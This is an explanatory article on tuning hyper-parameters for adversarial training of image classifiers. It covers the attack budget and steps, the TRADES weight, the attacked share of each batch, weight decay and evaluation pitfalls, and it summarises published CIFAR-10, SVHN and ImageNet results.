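# Hyper-parameter tuning for adversarially robust neural networks

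## What adversarial training is and which settings it has

Neural networks that classify images make confident mistakes when someone alters an image in a way that a person would barely notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% when they perturbed the digits with a simple one-step attack. Adversarial training is one of the most effective remedies. It generates adversarial examples against the network's current weights and trains the network to label them correctly.

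Adversarial training, like any training procedure, has hyper-parameters, which are values that a person fixes before training starts, such as the size of each weight update or the number of passes through the training data (epochs). One complete choice of these values is a setting, and tuning means comparing settings to find a good one. For some years researchers paid the choice little attention. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed 21 published implementations for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that is the field's main test bed. Initial learning rates ran from 0.01 to 0.3, training length from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes from 32 to 256. They argued that some of these differences could outweigh the gains that researchers credited to their new methods.

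### The threat model and the two accuracies

Training a network to resist small changes to its input, or measuring how well it does so, requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues define a set S of allowed perturbations δ, any of which the attacker may add to an input x. For images, S usually contains every δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, provided that none changes by more than ε. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness, or about 3% of the range. The attacker is usually assumed to be white-box, with access to the network's weights and the ability to compute gradients through it.

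*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes to an input can fool a network. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though each input changes by only ε, so it can be large for an image, which has thousands of inputs.

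Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs modified by a specified attack within a set perturbation budget. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter, ideal definition, which counts an input as an error if any allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer. No one can try every perturbation on a large network, so evaluations use a particular attack to approximate the worst case. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the ideal robust accuracy, and a better attack would bring it closer to that value.

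### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues put the whole procedure into one expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Here f is the network, θ its weights, y the correct label, and L the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation δ that maximizes the loss on one image while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the data. Ordinary training has only the outer level, with δ fixed at zero.

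Neither level can be solved exactly for a deep network. At the inner level, the loss has many local maxima, so an attack could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests that one run does nearly as well as many, at least among attacks that follow gradients, though gradients may still miss a rare perturbation that is much worse. At the outer level, the usual method treats the perturbed images as fixed data and takes a gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds here, so the support for the method is empirical, namely that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

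For tuning, the practical point is that one optimiser runs inside another, and each has its own step size and number of steps.

### One attack, worked by hand

The standard inner optimiser is projected gradient descent (PGD), and PGD-k means k gradient steps. Adversarial training that uses it goes by the name PGD-AT. Each step applies the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

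where α is the attack's step size. Take ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps, and count in units of 1/255, so that the budget is 8 and the step 2. Follow one pixel value that starts at 100.

The attack begins at a random point inside the budget, say δ = −3, which puts the pixel at 97. A forward pass through the network gives the loss on the whole perturbed image, and a backward pass gives the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value. Suppose the gradient for this pixel is positive, meaning that a brighter pixel increases the loss. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so δ rises by 2, to −1. If the sign stays positive, the next four steps take δ to 1, 3, 5 and 7. The sixth step would take it to 9, which is over budget, so the projection (here a simple clip) returns it to 8. The seventh step is clipped to 8 again. The other pixels have also been changing, so the sign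 of this pixel's gradient may flip. If it is negative at the eighth step, δ drops to 6. If it then turns positive again, δ returns to 8 at the ninth step and stays there at the tenth. The network then trains on an image in which this pixel is 108.

A second clip keeps the image valid. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that pixel values in 8-bit images cannot exceed 255, so a pixel that starts at 250 can increase by at most 5.

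Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to move a pixel from any starting point to either edge of the budget, since crossing the full range from −8/255 to 8/255 takes eight. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of the same size on CIFAR-10, enough to reach an edge from the centre but not to cross the full range. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) still uses the ten-step version to train its robust networks, with ε = 8/255 and a step of 2/255.

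The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the one-step case. It starts from δ = 0 and takes a single step of the full size ε:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y))$$

FGSM changes the same pixel from 100 to 108 or 92 in a single step, depending on one gradient computed at the original image. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this step gives the exact worst case. A deep network's gradient changes along the way, but FGSM does not recompute it. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made FGSM usable for training again by adding a random start, though robustness can still collapse suddenly if the step is too large.

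### The TRADES loss

PGD-AT trains on attacked images only. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty:

$$L(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the network's class probabilities before and after the attack. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second, which does not involve the label, rewards answers that stay the same under attack, and β sets its weight. (Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ; other works, including *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use β.) The attack maximises the divergence instead of the classification loss. Because the divergence and its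 gradient are both zero at the clean image, the attack has to start from a small random displacement.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight β on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. Clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5% at β = 0.1, compared with 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. They describe the method as not very sensitive to β and recommend values from 1 to 10. That description is generous, because raising β from 1 to 5, within the recommended range, lowered clean accuracy by about five points and raised robust accuracy by about six.

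### What a training run costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch of images. PGD-10 adds ten more pairs, for a total of eleven; *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general count as T+1 for T attack steps. The ratio in arithmetic operations is a little lower, because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, which halves the compute for its backward pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts the compute for TRADES in forward passes. An ordinary iteration takes about 3. A TRADES iteration with ten attack steps takes 27, or nine times as much: 20 for the attack steps, 1 for the clean prediction that the attack needs for comparison, and 6 for the loss and weight update. By the same count, plain PGD-AT takes 23, a bit under eight times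 as much as ordinary training. FGSM training takes far less, and Wong and colleagues equate one epoch of it with two ordinary epochs.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step adversarial training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a single graphics card. Wong and colleagues later reduced the time for seven-step training of a different network to 69 minutes by using a shorter schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. These changes also speed up ordinary training, so the ratio between the two remains, and tuning multiplies the extra compute by the number of trials. Trying every combination of three values for each of five hyper-parameters takes 243 runs, which equal nearly 2,200 ordinary runs if each needs nine times the compute. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) tested 19,208 configurations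 on three pairs of network and dataset and used about 50,000 GPU hours, although none of the runs went beyond 16 epochs.

### The hyper-parameters in four groups

The values below are common ones for CIFAR-10. Most come from the default setting of Pang and colleagues.

| Group | Hyper-parameter | What it fixes | Common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack | Budget ε | Largest change per pixel value | 8/255 |
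| | Step size α | Change per attack step | 2/255 |
| | Number of steps | Gradient steps per image | 10 |
| | Starting point | Where the attack begins | Random within the budget |
| | Loss | PGD-AT, or TRADES with weight β | β = 5 or 6 |
| | Adversarial share | Fraction of each batch under attack | 100% |
| | Batch-normalisation mode | Which statistics the network uses during the attack | Train or eval |
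| Optimiser | Learning rate | Size of each weight update | 0.1 at the start |
| | Momentum | Share of the last update carried over | 0.9 |
| | Weight decay | Shrinkage of weights per update | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | Batch size | Images per update | 128 |
| | Label smoothing | How far the target label falls short of full certainty | 0 to 0.2 |
| Schedule | Length | Number of epochs | 110 |
| | Learning-rate decay | When and how far the rate drops | Tenfold at epochs 100 and 105 |
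| | Warm-up | Gradual rise of the learning rate or ε from zero | None |
| | Weight averaging | Moving average of the weights, kept for evaluation | Decay 0.995, if used |
| | Stopping rule | Which saved copy of the network to keep | Best robust accuracy |
| Evaluation | Attack | Method that scores the network | PGD or AutoAttack |
| | Strength | Steps and random restarts | 10 to 50 steps, 1 to 10 restarts |
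| | Data | Images that the score comes from | Validation, then test |

The learning rate multiplies the gradient in every weight update. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low makes it slow. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one, which smooths out the noise between batches. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps enlarging it. A bigger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates per epoch, which is why people often change batch size and learning rate together.

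Batch normalisation layers rescale the network's internal signals to a standard mean and spread. In train mode, they take the mean and spread from the current batch and also add them to a running average. In eval mode, they use the stored running average without updating it. Adversarial training requires a choice of mode during the attack because the attack runs the network many times before each weight update. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode for this step, since train mode adds statistics from every unfinished perturbation to the running averages, making them less accurate when the network uses them at test time.

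The last row of the table concerns three separate sets of images. The optimiser uses the training images to update the weights. The validation images, which the optimiser never uses, are for comparing settings and deciding which saved copy of the network to keep. The test images are used once, after all choices are made, to measure the final score. If someone compares fifty settings on the test images and reports the best score, that score will be too high because it is partly due to luck. Robust tuning also requires attacking the validation images.

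### Why tuning is harder here than in ordinary training

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so tuning for it lacks the single obvious score that ordinary tuning has. Mądry and colleagues evaluated one CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy and got 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. A tuner who changes the attack between trials can therefore see an apparent ten-point improvement even when the network is unchanged.

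Clean and robust accuracy also trade off against each other, and an example from Zhang and colleagues shows that this need not be a defect of the training method. The example divides a line into strips of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker with budget ε can push every point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always predicts "positive" scores 50% on both clean and robust accuracy. Which classifier is better depends on the goal, which must be decided before searching over settings. Mendes and colleagues ran their comparisons separately for clean error, adversarial error and the average of the two.

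Finally, a bad setting may not show up in clean accuracy. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the clean validation error on digit images had levelled off while the adversarial validation error was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. Pang and colleagues found that a change in weight decay that barely affected clean accuracy lowered robustness by several points. Measuring robustness does reveal the problem, but it takes much more computation. By the operation count that Bartoldson and colleagues use, testing one image with a 20-step attack takes about 41 forward passes, compared with one for its clean accuracy.

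## Setting the strength of the training attack

The hyper-parameters of the training attack have no counterpart in ordinary training, so experience with ordinary networks is little help in choosing them. Four of them set the attack's strength: the budget ε, the number and size of the attack steps, the share of attacked images in each batch and, for TRADES, the weight β. Increasing any of them usually lowers clean accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy varies a lot, and past a certain strength robust accuracy falls too.

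### The training budget and the test budget

The training budget can differ from the test budget, though on CIFAR-10 most people set both to 8/255. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, follows this convention for most of its datasets. It explains that budgets are small because a perturbation too slight to see does not normally change what the picture shows, so the original label stays correct.

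Clean accuracy falls steadily as the training budget grows. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports results for ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES at β = 6. Their clean accuracy was 88.3% at a training budget of 4/255, 85.1% at 6/255, 82.3% at 8/255, 80.1% at 10/255 and 76.5% at 12/255.

Robust accuracy depends on how the training budget compares with the attack budget at test time. The field's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. In the same series, when AutoAttack had a budget of 4/255, the network trained at 4/255 kept 71.3% accuracy and the network trained at 8/255 kept 67.2%. (The caption beside the 71.3% figure gives a test budget of 8/255, but the network trained at 8/255 reached only 49.1% at that budget, so 71.3% makes sense only for a test at 4/255.) Someone who expects an attacker with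 a budget of 4/255 but trains at 8/255 to be safe therefore loses about four points of robust accuracy and six of clean accuracy.

Training with a slightly larger perturbation budget than the one used for evaluation can improve robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested a wide residual network at 8/255 with AutoAttack and one further attack. Raising the training budget of PGD-AT from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy from 50.8% to 51.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 83.6%. Clean accuracy was even lower, at 82.1%, with the intermediate budget of 8.8/255, but single runs are noisy. Repeated runs of the baseline varied by about 1.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 in robust accuracy. With 500,000 extra training images, the gain in robust accuracy shrank to 0.4 points. TRADES gained 0.9 points at 8.8/255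 without the extra images but lost robustness at both 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 with them, possibly because β already controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

By contrast, the older *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 on the 0–255 scale, tested at 8, and found the highest average robustness from training at 4, with three networks per budget. However, the tests were variants of PGD, and these networks did worse when the attack maximised a margin between class scores instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. The baseline network of Mądry and colleagues did about equally well against both. This difference suggests gradient masking, where misleading gradients weaken the attack and make a network look more robust than it is, so the result is weak evidence for training below the test budget.

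For PGD-AT, the perturbation budget used at test time is the natural starting value for training, and a budget 10 to 20% higher is worth trying if a gain of at most one percentage point matters.

### Steps and step size

With more steps, the attack can find a more damaging perturbation within the same budget. *Uncovering the Limits* varied the number of steps from 1 to 16. The table gives its results without extra data. It also lists the total distance the steps can cover if they all go in one direction, and the compute per image in forward passes, based on the operation count of Bartoldson and colleagues.

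| Steps | Step size (1/255) | Total reach (1/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.8% | 47.8% | 7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 11 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 86.3% | 50.1% | 19 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 23 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 85.9% | 51.3% | 35 |

The one-step row differs from the rest because single-step training can fail abruptly when the step size or perturbation budget is large. From two steps upwards, robust accuracy rises with diminishing returns. Going from 10 steps to 16 adds half a point but takes about 50% more compute, which most people would use elsewhere. Training with two steps comes within about three points of training with ten and takes less than a third of the compute, which makes it useful for trial runs.

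The experiment changed two things at once. With two or four steps the attack can travel 10/255 in total, while crossing the budget from one edge to the other takes 16/255. Part of the improvement at eight steps and beyond may therefore come from the longer reach. A tuner who cuts the number of steps should enlarge each step so that the product stays near or above 2ε, or the trial will confound the two. (Other methods save compute by ending the attack as soon as the network errs.)

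The strength of the attack also depends on the loss it maximises. *Uncovering the Limits* trained the same network with three attack losses. Cross-entropy gave 84.9% clean and 50.8% robust accuracy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence produced a weaker attack and gave 88.2% and 48.5%. The third was a margin loss, the difference between the highest score of any wrong class and the score of the right class. It gave the highest robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, at 54.7% against 53.9% for cross-entropy, but only 48.8% under the stronger test, so tuning against that PGD attack alone would have led to the wrong choice of loss.

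### The share of attacked images in each batch

Replacing only some of the images in a batch with adversarial ones saves compute and protects clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), attacking 4 of the 32 images in a batch raised accuracy under attack at ε = 8 from 27.8% to 69.4%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 78%. Attacking more than half the batch added little robustness and lowered clean accuracy by up to one further point, so most of the experiments attacked 16 images. These results may not hold for other attacks, because the paper used the same one-step method to generate adversarial examples for training and testing, and a network can learn to resist one weak attack without resisting others.

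*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) shows how much the test matters here. Its networks were trained on the attacked version of every image in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, plus a varying share of the clean images.

| Clean images added | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
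| None | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

In a test with ten attack steps, the mixture with all the clean images has higher clean and robust accuracy than purely adversarial training. With 2,000 steps, it has barely half the robust accuracy, a loss that doesn't show up in the ten-step test. Dropping the clean images lowers clean accuracy by almost 16 points, so a mixture may still be the right choice for someone who cares mostly about clean inputs.

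More recent methods choose which images to attack. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs PGD on only a fraction ρ of each batch, chosen by how close the images lie to the decision boundary or by their gradients. The loss also includes a clean term over the whole batch, weighted by λ. With ρ = 0.25, the attack takes about a quarter of the compute. Selection is random for the first two epochs because an untrained network's margins are unreliable. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) attacks only the images whose predicted class a simple attack can change, and reports comparable robustness at 2 to 3.5 times the speed.

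Yet it may be a poor choice to concentrate on vulnerable images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, built a set of 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images, and trained on the whole set until the learning rate dropped. Continuing on only the random images then gave better robustness than continuing on the whole set. Half of the set was hard images, far more than in normal data, so the harm is probably smaller in practice. The result is still evidence against assuming that the images easiest to attack are the most useful to train on. Attacking the full batch is the safer default for a final run until a selection rule has held up under a strong test.

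### The weight β in TRADES

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared TRADES with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs. With ResNet-18, TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (47.6% vs. 46.7%) but lower clean accuracy (79.7% vs. 82.9%). With a wide residual network, its robust accuracy was again 0.9 points higher, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

In *ExGrad* (2026), raising the weight β from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.4% and raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.2% to 53.1%. The gain in robust accuracy was roughly equal to the loss in clean accuracy, as in the earlier sweep by Zhang and colleagues.

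The gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost is likely to be smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. *D2R* (2025) trained a wide residual network with a related loss that has two weighted penalties. Raising the first weight from 0 to 30, with the second held at 1, lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised accuracy by 2.6 points under PGD-20 but only 1.1 under AutoAttack. The best combination, with weights of 30 and 20, had 86.0% clean accuracy and 54.0% under AutoAttack. If the TRADES weight behaves in the same way, more than half of the gain in a PGD sweep disappears under AutoAttack.

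A penalty can also be too heavy even when PGD accuracy doesn't drop. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) added a further penalty to TRADES and varied its weight from 1 to 5. PGD-20 accuracy barely changed, while AutoAttack accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly at 5. *ExGrad* has its own radius parameter, which widens the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy further. At a radius of 1.2, PGD-20 accuracy rose to 59.2% while both clean and AutoAttack accuracy fell.

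Some comparisons avoid the issue by fixing β. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large study of architectures and pretraining, sets it to 1 on the grounds that PGD-AT has no such weight and that tuning one for TRADES would be unfair. This argument has some merit, but fixing β is not neutral either. Zhang and colleagues found TRADES much less robust at β = 1 than at β = 5, so a ranking at β = 1 puts TRADES at a disadvantage. PGD-AT also has a comparable setting, its training budget. It would be fairer to give each method the same number of tuning trials, or to compare their best robust accuracies at equal clean accuracy.

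### Why too strong an attack stops a small network from learning

When the training attack is strong enough, the network stops learning and gives every image the same answer. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that this must happen to linear classifiers, because above a certain perturbation budget the weights that minimise the adversarial loss are all zero.

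Their sketch with a single weight θ makes the reason plain. The input is x = 1 and the loss is log(1 + e^{θx}), so training should push θ far below zero. An attacker with budget ε can change x to anything between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the worst case is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\right)$$

With ε = 0.6 and θ = −10, the exponent is −4 and the loss is about 0.02, so a confident classifier still does well. With ε = 1.2 and the same θ, the attacker can move the input from 1 to −0.2, across the boundary at zero. The exponent is then +2 and the loss is about 2.1. The lowest loss achievable at this ε is 0.69, at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores the input.

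The proof does not extend to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues saw much the same thing in experiments. During the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a large budget made the gradients small, and the weights barely moved from their random starting values. In the many networks whose units output zero for any negative input, adversarial training also favours dead units, which output zero for every image and so are insensitive to the attack. If a whole layer dies, no gradient passes back through it and the layers after it receive a constant. Narrow networks are at greater risk because their layers have fewer units to lose.

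Many small networks have enough capacity to be robust. Liu and colleagues point out that pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one. Training a small network at a constant large budget ε fails to find good weights, but raising ε gradually from zero often succeeds.

The evidence for transformers is so far mainly theoretical. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer trained on images that mix one informative patch with noise patches. With a small attack budget, adversarial training stays close to ordinary training. With a moderate budget, the attack cancels the signal that the attention mechanism learns from, so the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs more data or a clearer signal.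 Once the budget exceeds the strength of the informative patch, the guarantee of good performance on new images no longer holds.

### Tuning budget and share under a limit on lost accuracy

The attack budget and the share of each batch that is attacked act together, since a strong attack on half the batch can have a similar effect to a weaker one on all of it. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the two jointly, training LeNet-5, a small early network, on MNIST's handwritten digits and ResNet-32 on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. After clean training, both networks had over 99% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 17.6% for LeNet-5 and 0.4% for ResNet-32.

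For each dataset, they tried five values of ε and ten shares from 0.1 to 1.0. They trained each of the 50 combinations ten times and averaged the results. They always tested with PGD, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the SVHN budget is close to 8/255.

The two robustness surfaces peaked in different places, and the SVHN surface had several peaks. On both datasets, robustness rose with ε and share up to a point and then fell sharply. On MNIST the fall came at a share of 1.0 and ε of 0.3 or more, and on SVHN it was more pronounced. Duesterwald and colleagues attributed this to network capacity, noting that other researchers had trained a wider network on SVHN at a share of 1.0 and ε = 0.047. Their conclusion that no single setting suits every case holds for these two networks. The finer peaks are less reliable because the plots interpolate 900 points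 from 50 measured ones.

They then treated tuning as a search for the most robust setting within a user-set limit on how much clean accuracy the network may lose relative to clean training. They compared three search methods, giving each up to 100 trials. Grid search spaces its trials evenly, random search draws them at random, and a tree-structured Parzen estimator uses the results so far to propose the next trial. The estimator generally found good settings in the fewest trials, although random search did better with very few trials. All three came close to their best results after about 50 trials. They discarded every setting that lost too much clean accuracy, which sometimes left random search and the estimator with no settings when the limit was very tight.

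These are the settings that grid search found in 50 trials:

| Data | Limit on lost clean accuracy | Share | Training ε | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.86 | 0.49 | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | None | 0.48 | 0.049 | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 38.3% | 85.6% |

In the SVHN rows, clean training gave 99.3% accuracy, so a limit of 14 points on the loss of clean accuracy rules out any network below 85.3%. This excludes the unconstrained optimum, at 70.9%, and the search selects another peak. The constrained network's accuracy is 1.7 points lower under attack than the unconstrained network's, but 14.7 points higher on clean images. If an attacker alters a fraction p of inputs, the unconstrained network is more accurate overall only when 1.7p > 14.7(1 − p), or when p is above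 about 0.9. Few systems are attacked that often, so a search for robust accuracy alone would have picked the worse network for nearly all of them.

The unconstrained SVHN optimum trains at ε = 0.049 for a test at 0.03, an overshoot of more than 60%, though on only about half of each batch. With the limit in force, the training budget comes back to 0.032, almost equal to the test budget. On MNIST it drops below the test budget, at a cost of 0.7 points of robust accuracy. (The MNIST result slightly exceeds its limit, with a loss of 1.8 points on the test images, perhaps because the tuning used separate validation images.)

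The numbers are now dated. Both networks were small, both datasets are easier than CIFAR-10, and PGD was the only test. Testing only with PGD matters most for the constrained SVHN setting, in which 78% of each batch is clean. The ImageNet results above show that models trained on such mixtures can withstand a short PGD attack but fail against a long one, so 38.3% may be optimistic. The lasting contribution is the method of stating the acceptable loss first and then maximising robustness within it.

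### Budgets for single images, and larger budgets for all

With a uniform ε, images that the network barely classifies correctly get the same perturbation budget as images it classifies easily. Researchers have tried varying the budget by image, but they disagree about whether the harder images should get a larger or smaller one.

Wang and colleagues favour smaller perturbation budgets for images near the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and defined boundary images as those an attack could cause the network to misclassify with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255 or zero hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same reduction on the remaining images badly damaged robustness. Their full method also adds a second penalty term, so the smaller budgets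 account for only part of its gains. Compared with PGD-AT, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9% and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7%. On a wide residual network, it raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points and barely changed clean accuracy.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, suggest why training harder on difficult images may not work. They measured how far an attack shifts a trained network's output scores. In a network trained with PGD-AT, the attack shifted the scores less on images where it succeeded than on images where it failed. The network had already learned to keep its scores steady on the difficult images, but the attack still succeeded because the decision boundary was too close to them.

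Shrinking budgets can also badly hurt robustness. MMA, a method from 2020, adapts ε to each image's distance from the decision boundary. In a comparison that Wang and colleagues compiled for a variant of ResNet-18, it has 85.5% clean accuracy but only 37.2% under AutoAttack, while PGD-AT with weight averaging has 83.5% and 49.9%. The figures come from several papers with different training details, but those details are unlikely to fully explain a gap of more than 12 points under AutoAttack.

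*Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* provides evidence for the opposite policy. It leaves ε alone and increases the penalty on the more vulnerable images. With ResNet-18 at 8/255, it reached 50.4% under AutoAttack and 83.3% clean accuracy, compared with 49.1% and 82.3% for TRADES. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that the same ε raises the loss more on vulnerable images than on secure ones, so a uniform budget produces attacks of very uneven strength. This shows that uniform budgets need not be optimal, but not which images should get larger ones. Because either policy gains only about one point, per-image budgets should be tuned after the uniform ε and β.

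An earlier scheme addresses the "robustness cliff", a different problem in which accuracy drops sharply once the attacker's budget slightly exceeds the training budget. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) starts each training attack at a minimum ε and multiplies ε by a constant factor until the attack succeeds or ε reaches a maximum. Images that are easy to attack get small perturbations and harder ones get larger perturbations, so the network trains against a range of budgets.

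Training with perturbations far beyond 8/255 on every image requires changing the training method as well as ε. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) train for budgets such as 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where the change may be visible and some perturbed images no longer look like their original class to a person. Keeping the original label for those images would teach the network the wrong class, so their method aligns the network's predictions with what a person would see. They report better robustness than PGD-AT and TRADES at both the standard and larger budgets.

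## Weight decay, learning rate, batch size and optimiser

Changing weight decay can move robust accuracy by five percentage points or more, whereas reasonable changes to the training attack usually move it by one or two. Even so, few papers on adversarial training discuss weight decay. The main evidence comes from Pang and colleagues. Of the 21 implementations they surveyed, four used 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. The middle value probably comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the largest is common in ordinary deep learning.

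Pang and colleagues began their study because Rice, Wong and Kolter had reported much higher robustness for PGD-AT in 2020 than Mądry and colleagues had, even without early stopping. When Pang and colleagues compared Rice's code with the original TRADES code, they found different weight decays (5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴), different random starts for the attack and different batch-normalisation modes. In their own runs, switching between the two sets of settings could change robust accuracy by about five points.

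They then varied one hyper-parameter at a time on CIFAR-10, using PGD-AT at 8/255 without extra images. The defaults were stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and the common values tabulated earlier, including a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They trained ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and a width factor of ten. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 with five restarts, and they tested most of these with AutoAttack as well. Most of the figures appear to come from single runs. For configurations trained five times, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.1 to 0.24 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

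### Weight decay

These are the results for PGD-AT on WRN-34-10 and on a network twice as wide:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
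| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

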